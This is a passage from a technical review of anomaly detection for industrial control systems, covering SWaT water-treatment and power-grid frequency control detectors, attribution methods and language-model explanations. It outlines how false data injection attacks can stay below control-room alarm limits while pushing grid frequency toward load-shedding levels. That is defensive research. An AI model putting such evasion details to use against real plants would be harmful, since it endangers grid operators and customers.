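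The formula's ORP limit rises with the cube of the pH. At a flow of 2.5, the limit is 394 millivolts for a pH of 8.2 and 423 for a pH of 8.4. But for a given amount of hypochlorite, the ORP normally falls as the pH rises, so a controller that allowed for this would lower its limit at a higher pH. The pH may be a proxy for a variable the search couldn't use. Goh and colleagues list AIT402, an ORP meter in stage 4, as another control for P205, and a search confined to stage 2 would exclude it.

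The formula's units are also inconsistent. F + 1 adds one cubic metre an hour to the flow for no physical reason. If the engineer converted the flow from 2.5 cubic metres an hour to 41.7 litres a minute, the limit at a pH of 8.4 would rise from 423 to 579 millivolts. A formula with physical meaning has constants that convert along with the units. GeCo's equation for the first tank has such a constant, 0.192, which an engineer can use to calculate the area of the tank's floor and check it against a measurement. The cube of the pH can't be checked that way, and the only evidence for it, as for a neural network, is that it matched the training data.

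This matters most when conditions change, because the formula worked for the pH and ORP values in the training recording and there is no reason to expect it to hold elsewhere. Nijsse and colleagues found that SWaT's chemical readings did shift between the normal and attack recordings. A harmless drop in pH would not affect a PLC that compares the ORP with a fixed limit, but it could make the recovered formula predict the wrong pump state and raise a false alarm.

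Zhou and colleagues' readability measure can't detect this problem because it only counts and weights symbols. If the pH and the flow swapped places in the formula, the complexity score would stay the same.

A P205 alarm is still useful, because it shows the operator that the pump is off when it should be on according to the readings. In the recorded attack, that pointed to the right device. The alarm would be less helpful if an attacker falsified the pH instead. With the flow at 2.5 and the ORP at 400 millivolts, changing the pH reading from 8.4 to 6 would lower the limit to 154. The formula would then predict that the pump should be off, and the operator would get an alarm about a pump that was working correctly. The formula would still narrow the search to that pump and three sensors.

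A detector without a readable formula can also identify the actuator. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*, a 2021 paper, describes neural networks that predicted actuator states from PLC inputs with nearly 100% accuracy on a six-stage water treatment testbed. They detected all 120 changes to the PLC code that had an effect. Because the test used deliberate code changes rather than SWaT's recorded attacks, the result can't be compared with SRLR's F1. But a network of this kind can also report that P205 is off when it should be on. With SRLR's formula, an engineer can also calculate the ORP at which the pump should have stopped and compare it with the limit the operator meant to set.

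## Detecting false measurements in grid frequency control

SRLR cannot detect an attacker who falsifies the frequency and tie-line readings sent to the grid's controller without altering the controller itself. A detector for this attack needs another way to work out what the readings should be. Engineers first used models of the grid for this, and later neural networks.

### Forecasting the control error

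In *Model-Based Attack Detection and Mitigation for Automatic Generation Control*, Sridhar and Govindarasu (2014) first worked out what a careful attacker could achieve on a simulated three-area grid whose controller sends a correction every five seconds. The attacker falsifies one area's readings so that the area seems to have too much power, and its generators reduce their output. Real demand then exceeds generation, and the frequency falls.

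The attacker has to push the frequency down to 59.3 hertz to do damage, because protective equipment starts disconnecting customers at that level. The attacker also has to keep the area control error (ACE) below 50 megawatts, the assumed limit for an alarm in the control room, to stay hidden. Attacks that scaled the readings met both conditions with any scaling parameter between 0.023 and 0.049, so a fixed limit on the ACE cannot catch every damaging attack.

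Sridhar and Govindarasu's detector predicts the ACE from the load forecast that operators already produce. Before each hour, a program adds typical forecasting errors to the forecast, runs a copy of the frequency controller on the resulting load, and records the ACE values. The detector then applies two rules to the measured ACE:

- **Range.** The program estimates how probable each ACE value is, starts from the most probable one, and widens the range until it holds a chosen share of the total, such as 90%. A measured value outside this range is an anomaly.
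- **Sum.** The program adds up the measured ACE over the hour and subtracts the forecast total. A difference larger than a set tolerance is an anomaly. Like GeCo's running sum, this rule catches slow attacks.

In a simulated day of operation, a scaling attack that began at 10 am pushed the ACE to 28.2 megawatts, above the forecast maximum of 6.5, so the first rule raised an alarm. A gradual attack in the afternoon was harder to detect. The second rule detected it only after the attack's first hour, when the total for that hour was 59.5 megawatts, above the limit of 49.8. The detector also raised one false alarm, shortly after 6 am.

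After an alarm, the controller ignores its measurements for a while and issues corrections based on the forecast. This makes a false alarm less harmful. In the test, the frequency stayed within acceptable limits after a false alarm at 6 am.

An operator can easily understand such an alarm because it compares a measured value in megawatts with a forecast. The ACE combines the frequency and tie-line readings, so the alarm does not show which of them is false.

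The method also depends heavily on the forecast. Sridhar and Govindarasu had no matching forecasts for their load data, so they treated the recorded load as the forecast and added artificial errors to create the "real" load. The test therefore included no unforeseen heatwaves or power cuts. They also retuned both rules for each hour using simulated attacks. Ashok, Sridhar and colleagues later moved the method from simulation to a laboratory testbed in *Testbed-based performance evaluation of Attack Resilient Control for AGC* (2016).

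### Where linear models go wrong

Other detectors predict the individual readings from equations for the grid. Du, Wang and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Cyber Attacks in Power System AGC Using a Drifted Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Process*, set out the usual linear model. Two of its equations are

rate of change of ΔP_tie = K_tie × (Δf₁ − Δf₂)

rate of change of ΔP_g = (ΔP_ref − Δf/R − ΔP_g) / T_g

In the first equation, the flow from area 1 to area 2 rises as long as area 1 has the higher frequency. If an attacker raises only area 1's frequency reading, the equation predicts an increase in flow that the tie-line meter does not show, which leaves a residual.

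The second equation describes the governor, which adjusts a generator's turbine. The governor's output P_g moves towards the level set by the controller's command P_ref and the local frequency. T_g determines how quickly the output moves, and R determines how strongly the governor reacts to frequency.

Real generators depart from this model in at least three ways, and each can create a residual without an attack.

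One source of model error is the governor dead band. With the settings Du and colleagues use for their first area, a drop of 0.01 hertz should make the governors add 3.3 megawatts. If the dead band is 0.02 hertz, they add nothing, and the model is wrong by 3.3 megawatts.

Generators also have a maximum rate at which their output can change, typically about 3% of capacity per minute for a thermal plant. At that rate, a 500-megawatt generator can add 15 megawatts a minute. If the controller signals for an increase of 40 megawatts, a linear model with time constants under a second predicts that almost all of the increase will occur within a few seconds, but the generator needs two minutes and 40 seconds.

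Finally, messages and machinery cause delays. If a command rises by 2 megawatts a second and takes effect two seconds late, the output is 4 megawatts below the prediction throughout the rise.

An engineer can raise the alarm threshold to allow for such errors, but a false reading of similar size then goes unnoticed. Ge (2026) points out in *K-Nearest Neighbor-Based Detection and Mitigation of False Data Injection Attacks* that these effects can either hide an attack or look like one. *Mitigation of false data injection attacks on automatic generation control considering nonlinearities* concludes that security studies must account for them.

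In *A Tractable Fault Detection and Isolation Approach for Nonlinear Systems* (2014), the researchers divided a standard 118-bus grid model into two areas and simulated an intruder who injected a false 14-megawatt step into the frequency control of one. A residual filter that ignored the nonlinear terms worked perfectly on data from a linear simulation but failed on data from the full nonlinear simulation. A second filter, designed to tolerate the nonlinear behaviour, worked on both.

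An engineer can design such a filter without writing down all the nonlinear equations. *Dynamic Anomaly Detection with High-fidelity Simulators* (2020) starts with a filter based on a simplified linear model, then fits it to runs of a detailed grid simulator so that it learns to discount the mismatch between the linear model and the simulator. This method still requires someone to build and maintain an accurate simulator.

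### Autoencoders that need no grid model

In *Attack Detection in Automatic Generation Control Systems using LSTM-Based Stacked Autoencoders*, Musleh, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoided using a grid model, arguing that precise parameters are hard to obtain in practice and that linearised models lead to wrong decisions. Their detector, like EncDec-AD, is an LSTM autoencoder that raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is large.

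The test system was a 39-bus model of the New England grid, split into three areas and run on a real-time digital simulator. The neural network received three frequencies and three tie-line flows four times a second. It was trained on 50 minutes of normal operation, in which loads varied by up to 30%. Each signal had its own alarm threshold, set at its largest reconstruction error on normal data, so an alarm also indicates which measurement looks wrong.

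The detector caught false steps as small as 0.01 hertz, as well as replayed recordings and readings that drifted slowly away from the truth. It missed the first part of some gradual attacks, when the false amount was still tiny. On a test set of 12,000 samples, half of them under attack, the main results were:

| Detector | Trained on labelled attacks | Attack samples flagged | Normal samples flagged |
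|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | No | 97.56% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | Yes | 100% | 10.90% |

The autoencoder had the highest accuracy in the comparison, 98.78%, and checked each sample in less than 10 milliseconds. These were strong results for 2023. Later work has applied deep models to harder conditions. *Novel Data-Driven Models for Detecting and Mitigating False Data Injection Attacks* (2025), for instance, covers attacks that combine false data with blocked communication.

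Musleh and colleagues say they had no false alarms because setting the threshold from normal data eliminates them. That holds only while the grid behaves as it did in the recording. At four samples a second, the 6,000 normal test samples cover 25 minutes. If false alarms occurred independently, seeing none in that time would be compatible with a true rate of up to about seven an hour.

Du and colleagues tested what happens when the load changes. They trained an autoencoder with the same layer sizes on a simulated two-area grid and compared it with two detectors based on the grid's equations. One was an observer, a program that runs the equations alongside the grid and compares the results with the grid's readings. The other, their own method, estimates coefficients such as K_tie from the last 300 samples and raises an alarm if an estimate moves more than four standard deviations from its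 recent average.

They set each detector to flag about 1% of normal samples, then changed the load without any attack:

| Load | Coefficient estimates | Observer | LSTM autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for calibration | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Higher in one area | 1.0% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Higher in both areas | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Fluctuations doubled in one area | 0.7% | 1.5% | 42.8% |
| Fluctuations doubled in both areas | 1.2% | 3.7% | 59.4% |

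The autoencoder's false alarms became unmanageable when the load fluctuated more than before, but the test put it at a disadvantage in two ways. Its threshold was fixed, whereas the other two detectors' thresholds adjusted to recent data. The simulated grid was also linear, with no dead band or rate limit, so the equations in those detectors suited it unusually well. An operator could also train an autoencoder on more varied loads.

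In the attack tests, when an attacker slowly raised one frequency reading, the true frequency fell to 59.5 hertz after 61.4 seconds. By then, all three detectors had raised an alarm, the observer after 2.0 seconds, the coefficient method after 2.6 and the autoencoder after 7.6. When the attacker raised both areas' readings by the same amount, the coefficient method took 25.8 seconds and the autoencoder 45. The observer never raised an alarm, probably because equal changes to Δf₁ and Δf₂ leave their difference unchanged, so the tie-line equation still holds.

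The coefficient method is interpretable because each number it monitors has a physical meaning and an expected value. It was also more accurate than the neural network on this linear grid.

### A network with a curve on every connection

Saber and colleagues extract their formula from a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), a type of neural network. *A Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Interpretable Cyberattack Detection in AGC Systems* (Jilan, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the network was trained and tested. Saber and Paranjape also co-wrote that paper.

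In an ordinary neural network, each connection multiplies a number by a weight, and each node adds up what it receives and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a KAN, every connection has its own curve, which training can bend into almost any shape, and the nodes only add. The idea comes from a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. Any continuous function of n variables, each between 0 and 1, can take the form

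F(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σₖ Φₖ( Σₗ Ψₖₗ(xₗ) ), with k running from 1 to 2n + 1

where each Φ and Ψ is a function of a single variable. Multiplication shows how this can work:

x·y = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

The right side uses only sums and single-variable functions, so a KAN could reproduce it with straight lines in its first layer and two parabolas in its second.

The curves are B-splines, short polynomial pieces joined smoothly at the points of a grid. A finer grid allows more detailed curves. Since each curve has one input and one output, an engineer can plot it and see, for example, that the score rises steeply once a reading passes a certain value.

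### Eighteen numbers for each minute

The KAN receives summary statistics instead of the raw readings. Jilan and colleagues cut the simulation into 60-second windows, each with 300 readings of the tie-line flow and 300 of the frequency in each of the two areas. For each of these three signals, they calculate the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum, skewness (how lopsided the distribution of readings is) and kurtosis (how often extreme values occur). This reduces 900 readings to 18 numbers.

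Suppose the frequency in area 2 stays at its set value while an attacker adds a false deviation that grows steadily from 0 to 0.06 hertz over the minute. The measured deviation then has a mean of 0.03 hertz, a minimum of 0, a maximum of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.017. Its skewness is zero, and its kurtosis is 1.8, compared with 3 for normally distributed noise. The attack is therefore clearly visible in these statistics.

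The six statistics do not depend on the order of the readings, so a deviation that shrinks from 0.06 hertz to 0 produces the same values as one that grows through those readings in reverse order. None of the statistics compares two signals at the same moment, so the network cannot directly check whether the tie-line flow follows the difference between the frequencies.

The dataset contains 20,000 windows from a simulated two-area grid, half of them under attack. The attacks include ramps, scaling and combined changes to several signals. Jilan and colleagues shuffled the windows and used 12,000 for training, 4,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing. The network has one hidden layer and a single output, which classifies the window as normal or attacked.

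Their description of the grid includes a dead band of about 0.5 hertz, a rate limit and delays. That dead band seems too wide, since protective equipment starts disconnecting customers at a deviation of 0.7 hertz. If the simulation used that value, its governors would not have responded to almost any ordinary disturbance.

### From curves to a formula

To extract a formula, a program compares each learned curve with a library of named functions, including powers up to x⁴, the exponential, the logarithm, the sine and the tangent. It stretches and shifts each candidate to fit the curve and keeps the best match. It then combines the matches into one long formula that takes the 18 statistics as inputs and indicates an attack when the result is above zero.

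Jilan and colleagues did this twice, first with the full network and then after pruning, which removes connections that contribute little. They retrained the pruned network, a step called fine-tuning, to recover some of the lost accuracy. The error counts below follow from the percentages they published for the 4,000 test windows:

| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False alarms | Missed attacks |
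|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.28% | 98.02% | 96.5% | 39 | 70 |
| Formula from the full network | 83.55% | 78.24% | 92.95% | 517 | 141 |
| Pruned network | 95.97% | 96.56% | 95.35% | 68 | 93 |
| Formula from the pruned network | 95.9% | 95.54% | 96.3% | 90 | 74 |

The first formula lost 13.73 percentage points of accuracy, which Jilan and colleagues attribute to the difference between splines and named functions. Training can adjust one part of a spline without affecting the rest, so the curve may bend in one place and be flat elsewhere. A sine or a parabola has a fixed shape and may fit such a curve badly.

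Pruning helps partly because it leaves fewer curves to replace. With 18 inputs and, say, five hidden nodes, the full network has 95 curves. If each replacement changed the final score by about 0.1 in a random direction, the combined error would typically be around 1.0. With only 30 curves, it would be about 0.55. Fine-tuning then refits the remaining curves to the task. Judging by the result, the retrained curves were much closer to functions in the library.

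With the first formula, false alarms rose thirteenfold while missed attacks only doubled, which suggests that the replacements pushed most scores upwards. Raising the cut-off above zero might therefore have recovered part of the lost accuracy without any pruning.

### What the readable version costs

The readable formula was about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network, which an operator who did not need a formula would use. Out of 4,000 windows, the full network made 109 errors and the formula made 164, with false alarms rising from 39 to 90. Most of the loss in accuracy came from pruning the network, since the formula and the pruned network differed by only 0.07 percentage points, or three windows.

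That drawback is small if engineers can read the formula, but Saber and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to read. Even after pruning, it includes all 18 statistics, nested sines, a tangent, and constants with up to 15 digits. An engineer can calculate the result for any window but could hardly predict how it would change if the tie-line flow became less steady.

Some parts of the formula make sense. The term −7.27 × (kurtosis of the frequency in area 2) raises the score when the kurtosis falls. A steady ramp lowers the kurtosis, as in the example above, so this term could help detect one.

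Jilan and colleagues go further. They call this coefficient the largest in the formula, note that the standard deviation of the same signal also has a large one, and conclude that area 2 of their grid is more vulnerable to attack. The formula does not support this well. It also contains the term

23.7 × sin(0.378 × kurtosis of the tie-line flow − 1.20)

which can change the score by up to 23.7 × 0.378 = 9.0 for each unit of kurtosis, more than the 7.27 for area 2. Coefficients also depend on the units and typical range of each statistic, and several statistics appear in more than one place. At most, a coefficient shows what helped to separate the simulated attacks from the simulated normal windows, which partly depends on how the researchers designed the attacks.

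Unlike attribution methods such as Shapley values, the formula is the complete calculation, so an auditor can check it and run it without the original software. However, it does not explain an alarm in terms an operator would use, such as a flow that is 20 megawatts too high.

### Known attacks, waiting time and false alarms

The KAN is also hard to compare with the autoencoder of Musleh and colleagues because only the KAN was trained on labelled attacks. Its test windows came from the same simulation and mix of attacks as its training windows. Musleh and colleagues warn that detectors trained on labelled attacks may miss attacks unlike those in their training data. Training the KAN without one type of attack, such as ramps, and then testing it on that type could show whether it has this weakness.

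The task may also be fairly easy for any detector with labelled examples. Ge's method stores labelled samples and gives each new one the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. On another simulated two-area grid with a dead band, a rate limit and delays, it reached an accuracy of 95.2% and flagged 3.5% of normal samples. This very simple classifier came close to the KAN formula's 95.9%, but the data differ, so the scores do not show which method is better.

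Saber and colleagues report a detection time of 0.153 seconds, which covers computation but not the 60 seconds of readings the detector must first collect. In Du and colleagues' first attack, the frequency reached 59.5 hertz after 61.4 seconds, so a detector that waited for a full minute of attack data would leave the operator just over a second to respond. Checking a new window every few seconds might detect the attack earlier, when only part of the window contained false readings, but accuracy on separate one-minute windows does not measure how well that would work.

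The balanced test set also makes the formula's precision look better than it would be in daily use. Half of the test windows contained attacks, whereas nearly every window on a real grid would be normal. In the test, 95.54% of the formula's alarms were correct, but it also flagged 90 of about 2,000 normal windows, or 4.5%. A day has 1,440 one-minute windows, so the same rate would produce about 65 false alarms a day, compared with about 28 for the full network. If one minute a day were under attack, about one in 68 of the formula's alarms would be real.

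The true figure could be lower, because the normal test windows contained disturbances such as load changes, and quiet minutes might cause fewer false alarms. An operator could also raise the cut-off and accept more missed attacks. But a limit of one false alarm a day means flagging no more than 0.07% of normal windows. In a test with 2,000 normal windows, that is one or two false alarms, too few to measure the rate reliably. Weeks of ordinary grid recordings without attacks would give a much better estimate.

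## Explaining the alarms of deep detectors

Jilan and colleagues extracted a formula from a neural network for grid frequency control, but few engineers could follow it. The alternative is to keep the network and use an attribution method to rank the signals after each alarm.

### Three ways to rank the signals

The simplest method ranks signals by their reconstruction error, or by their prediction error if the network forecasts. The detector has already calculated these errors, so the ranking takes almost no extra computation. However, a working valve can rank above the falsified meter, as it did in GDN's alarm on WADI.

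Gradient-based methods calculate how much the anomaly score would change if one of the network's input readings changed slightly. Methods based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, start from the network's output for typical readings. They swap in the actual readings one at a time, record how much each swap changes the output, and average each reading's changes over every possible order of swaps.

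Suppose a tiny network monitors only valve MV101 (1 for open, 0 for closed) and flow meter FIT101, scaled so that the flow through the open valve is 0.8. It predicts that the valve will stay as it is and that

next flow = 0.6 × valve + 0.25 × flow

This correctly gives 0.8 when the valve is open and 0 when it is closed. An attacker now reports the valve as closed while it is open. The network predicts a flow of 0.2 from the valve reading of 0 and the flow reading of 0.8. The error in the flow is therefore 0.6, and its square, 0.36, is the whole anomaly score.

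| Method | Valve MV101 | Flow meter FIT101 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0 | 0.36 | Flow meter |
| Gradient of the score | −0.72 | −0.30 | Valve |
| Shapley value for the predicted flow | −0.30 | +0.10 | Valve |

The valve's gradient is −2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.72. For the Shapley values, we assume the valve is open half the time, so the typical readings are 0.5 for the valve and 0.4 for the flow, and the typical prediction is 0.4. The false valve reading lowers that prediction by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the flow reading raises it by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, giving a prediction of 0.2. In a real network, unlike in this formula, the order of the swaps affects the result. There are far too many orders to try, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the values from samples.

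The gradient and the Shapley values correctly rank the falsified valve first. But suppose the valve really is closed and the attacker reports a false flow of 0.8. The network then receives the same readings, so every number in the table stays the same and both methods still rank the valve first, even though the falsified reading is now the flow meter's. An attribution describes the network's calculation, so it cannot distinguish two attacks that produce the same readings.

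### How often the attacked signal ranks near the top

Before 2024, the evidence for such rankings was limited. Kravchik and Shabtai traced eight of ten SWaT attacks to the right place using only the few signals with the largest errors, but left the other attacks out. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested 156 manipulations of single signals: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI, and 89 they created in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process.

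They trained three deep networks to forecast the next readings from the last 50 samples. One was an LSTM, one a GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM), and one a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns. They also ran PASAD and a linear autoregressive model, which predicts each signal from its own past. For each detected attack, they ranked the signals by error at the moment of the first alarm:

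| Detector | Attacked signal ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
| PASAD | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Linear autoregression | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

The average rank is the attacked signal's position divided by the number of signals, so 0 is best and random ordering gives about 0.5. For a plant with 51 signals, like SWaT, the three networks' averages correspond to roughly seventh to tenth place, which is much better than chance but far from the "top few" that earlier work suggested. PASAD's percentages are uncertain because Fung and colleagues give its number of detected attacks as 130 in one place and 93 in another.

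PASAD and the linear model probably did worse because they treat each signal separately. When the plant responds to an attack, the signals that respond look as abnormal as the one the attacker changed.

Fung and colleagues then tried eight attribution methods on the networks. Four use gradients, and the simplest of these, the saliency map, did at least as well as its three refinements, which average gradients over several inputs. The other four only need to run the network repeatedly. LIME and LEMNA change the input slightly many times and fit a simpler model to the network's responses. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and a counterfactual method replaces a signal's values and records how the error changes.

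At the time of the alarm, the three best methods (the saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA) all did worse than the plain error ranking, with average ranks between 0.193 and 0.257.

### Timing and type of attack

The timing of the alarm explains much of this. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of the chemical analyser AIT504, and the GRU network gave its alarm more than 100 seconds later, after many other signals had drifted in response. An alarm in the first seconds is also a problem, because most of the network's 50 input samples still come from before the attack.

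Rankings were usually best when the alarm came between 50 and 99 samples after the start. For LEMNA on the GRU network, the average rank was 0.093 for alarms in that period and 0.402 for earlier ones. However, only 31 of the three networks' 302 detections came in that period.

Fung and colleagues also calculated attributions from the 50 samples that began exactly when the attack did. The ranges below cover the three networks:

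| Method | At the alarm | From the start of a detected attack | From the start of a missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.141–0.187 | 0.146–0.177 | 0.334–0.379 |
| Saliency map | 0.221–0.257 | 0.150–0.192 | 0.178–0.186 |
| SHAP | 0.193–0.224 | 0.139–0.171 | 0.172–0.195 |
| LEMNA | 0.236–0.246 | 0.083–0.112 | 0.106–0.136 |

LEMNA improved from worse than the error ranking to clearly better. Operators can't get this result during an incident because they don't know when the attack began. The result is more useful afterwards, when an investigator can go through the plant's historian and try different starting points.

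The type of device also mattered. With the LSTM network, LEMNA's average rank was 0.034 for actuators with a continuous range, 0.084 for sensors and 0.248 for actuators with a few fixed states, such as a valve that is open or closed. This is probably because attribution methods treat "open" and "closed" as points on a scale. That is a problem for a plant like SWaT, whose pumps and valves mostly switch between fixed states. Small manipulations were also harder to trace than large ones. LEMNA did much worse when an attacker changed several signals at once (about 0.25, compared with 0.07 for one signal).

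Because the methods fail in different cases, Fung and colleagues averaged the error ranking, the saliency map and LEMNA, giving the last two more weight for actuators. The average beat each method alone and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. They chose the weight and the delay using the same attacks they tested on, so the gain might be smaller at a new plant.

They also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate the usefulness of such lists from 1 to 5. A list of ten signals that omitted the attacked one in 5% of cases scored 4.29. The score fell to 2.86 with 20% omissions and to 1.57 with 40%, below the 2.43 given to a list of all 34 signals in the example. In the tests above, the networks' top ten omitted the attacked signal in 28% to 34% of cases. Seven people are too few for precise figures, but a short list that often omits the attacked signal may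 be less useful than the full list.

Other researchers have since applied attribution to more detectors, often without measuring whether it identifies the right device. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes University of Bristol work, presented in July 2024, that added SHAP, LIME and two other methods to a pair of SWaT detectors. Together the detectors caught 40 of 41 attacks, but the article gives no accuracy figure for the explanations.

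For grid frequency control, *Explainable AI-Enhanced Detection of Cyber Attacks on AGC Systems* (Ozturk, Mohammadpourfard and colleagues, 2025) uses SHAP to show the role of features such as the frequency and the area control error. The result is sensible, but an abnormal area control error doesn't show which measurement is false, as with Sridhar and Govindarasu's detector.

### Attention between signals

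Some networks already contain a part that looks like an explanation. In an attention mechanism, the network combines information from several signals using weights that add up to 1 and change with the readings. A designer can draw the largest weights as arrows between devices.

Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, built an attention-based detector for SWaT. For each alarm, it lists the three signals with the largest errors and draws the strongest attention links to and from them. The errors therefore determine which signals are listed, and attention adds only the links.

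The detector raises an alarm when a jump in its score is larger than almost any in normal data. It detected 20 of the 36 attacks that had a physical effect, with about one false alarm expected every three hours. Its point-wise F1 was 0.03 because it flags only sudden increases. A threshold chosen to maximize F1 raised it to 0.77, but the detector then detected only 15 attacks.

Koistinen and colleagues published an assessment of every attack, which is rare and very useful. These are some of the entries:

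| Attack | Time of first counted alarm | Signals listed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reading from pressure meter DPIT301 | 14 minutes after the start | FIT601, DPIT301, P602 | Right device, late |
| LIT301 lowered slowly | 28 minutes after the start, just after the end | LIT301 and four others | Right device, late |
| Pump P302 shut for almost ten hours | 37 minutes after the start | Mostly flow and pressure meters, never P302 | Wrong devices |
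| Pumps P101 and P102 kept off | 4 seconds after the start | FIT601, P602, MV301 | Wrong devices |
| LIT301 lowered by 1 millimetre a second | 18 minutes after the end | MV303, FIT301, DPIT301 | Unrelated, counted as missed |

The detector listed at least one signal the attacker had changed in 15 of the 20 detected attacks (75%). This figure is slightly high, because an alarm outside the attack period counted as a detection only if it listed an attacked signal. Without the four attacks counted this way, the figure is 11 of 16, or 69%.

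Attention worked best on the DPIT301 attack, where the strongest links connected the pressure meter in stage 3 with the flow meter and pump in stage 6. These distant parts of the plant do depend on each other, because stage 6 supplies the water for the repeated flushing that the attack sets off.

The attack on P101 and P102 shows how easily people can read too much into the links. Koistinen and colleagues suggest that its effects spread downstream to the three listed devices, but the alarm came only four seconds after the pumps turned off. The same three devices had appeared in an alarm during an earlier attack on LIT101, and all of them take part in flushing the membranes. The detector may have responded to a routine flush instead.

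Koistinen and colleagues judged the links by comparing them with the plant's known structure. In their summary, they count 12 of the 20 sets as correct, but in their attack-by-attack table they mark eight as correct and 12 as partly correct. For an attack on AIT504, for example, they call the links "influence pathways" and say the links are not evidence of strict physical causation. Two pumps that often run together can have a strong link without affecting each other. Giving the network a map of the plant removed many such links, but it could also hide real connections between distant stages.

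The explanations did help expose a bad detector. A version that used only summaries of network traffic detected nine attacks, but its alarms consistently pointed to the wrong PLCs. Koistinen and colleagues concluded that it had detected the attacks by chance, which the number of detections alone would not have revealed.

### Written explanations from language models

People still have to interpret a ranked list or a graph, so several researchers have used language models to write the explanation. Sharshar, Saber and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Framework for Explainable Cyberattack Detection in Automatic Generation Control*, did this for false data injection on a simulated two-area grid. Their detector was LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It has too many trees for a person to follow, although it is not a deep network.

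LightGBM classified 95.13% of one-minute recordings correctly. It detected 91.6% of attacks and flagged about 1.3% of normal recordings, or around 19 false alarms a day if it checked every minute of normal operation.

After an alarm, a language model received summary statistics for the two areas' frequencies and the tie-line flow, along with LightGBM's verdict and confidence. It had to name the attacked signal, estimate the attack's size and starting time, and justify its answer. The results for 100 attacks, with different numbers of solved examples in the prompt, included:

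| Language model | Examples | Right signal | Average error in size (per unit) | Average error in start time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 83% | 0.143 | 3.87 s |
| GPT-4o mini | 20 | 93% | 0.075 | 2.19 s |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20 | 87% | 0.040 | 2.12 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 | 88% | 0.026 | 2.37 s |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20 | 65% | 0.020 | 2.05 s |

GPT-4o mini's 93% is strong, since guessing among three signals would give 33%. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 97%. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. GPT-4o mini's estimates of attack size were weaker. Their average error was 0.075, about a third of the size of an attack that Sharshar and colleagues show (0.214).

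All 100 cases were real attacks, so the test does not show what the language model would write after a false alarm, when it is told that an attack has occurred and asked which signal was the target. Sharshar and colleagues leave misleading explanations to future work.

*Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) applies a language model and a digital twin, a software copy that follows the state of the plant, to SWaT. The twin replays recorded readings in 30-second windows and calculates statistics such as slopes, without simulating any physics. Hand-written rules then check for four patterns: a falsely rising level, a valve that switches rapidly, frozen sensors and a slow drift. The language model examines the window only if no rule matches. It must answer in a fixed format, and a filter rejects physically impossible answers.

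The system detected every attack without a false alarm, but there were only four attacks, all injected into a stretch of 1,400 samples, or about 23 minutes. Kampourakis and colleagues had tuned the rules to SWaT and checked them only on these four scenarios. Two quite different language models gave identical final results, which suggests that the rules determined those results almost entirely.

A longer run is less encouraging. Over the first 10,000 samples of the recording, the system raised two brief alarms, at samples 4,896–4,902 and 7,586–7,597. Kampourakis and colleagues say both matched real abnormal behaviour. But according to Koistinen and colleagues' attack times, that stretch contains six of SWaT's attacks, and both alarms appear to fall between them. If the sample numbers count seconds from the start of the recording, the system missed all six.

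Woo and colleagues tested their detector on the whole SWaT recording and report an F1 of 0.892. If the detector's numerical checks give a clear result, a language model explains it but can't change it. If the result is unclear, for example because the current combination of pump and valve states is new, the language model makes the decision itself. In their worked example, an attacker forced valve MV101 open, and the generated text correctly suggested checking MV101 and pump P101. They did not score the texts across all the attacks.

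### Can an explanation be wrong about the detector?

An explanation can fail by pointing to the wrong device or by giving the wrong reason for the detector's alarm. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies what actually made the detector raise the alarm.

| Explanation | Relation to the detector | Can it be wrong about why the detector alarmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule or equation | It is the test that raised the alarm | No |
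| Ranked errors | They are the parts of the score | No, but they don't show why the predictions were wrong |
| Gradients | They measure the network's response to tiny changes | Yes, if larger changes have a different effect |
| SHAP, LIME and LEMNA | They estimate the network's behaviour from samples or a simpler model | Yes |
| Attention links | They show one step of the network's calculation | Yes, because later steps also matter |
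| Language model's text | The model writes it from a summary of the readings and the verdict | Yes |

Attention weights can mislead even though the network uses them, because a signal's contribution also depends on its value. A signal with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 contributes 0.4. The graph would show the first link as stronger, although it contributes less.

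A language model that receives only a summary has even less information about how the detector reached its verdict. In the experiment by Sharshar and colleagues, GPT-4o mini had no access to LightGBM's trees, so it could not determine which readings had led to the verdict. It was in effect a second detector that identified the target independently, and it could name the right signal even if LightGBM had raised the alarm because of something else.

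The results of Fung and colleagues show the same separation. LEMNA ranked the attacked signal almost as well for attacks the network missed as for those it detected. The missed attacks raised no alarm, so a good ranking can't be evidence that LEMNA found the reason for an alarm.

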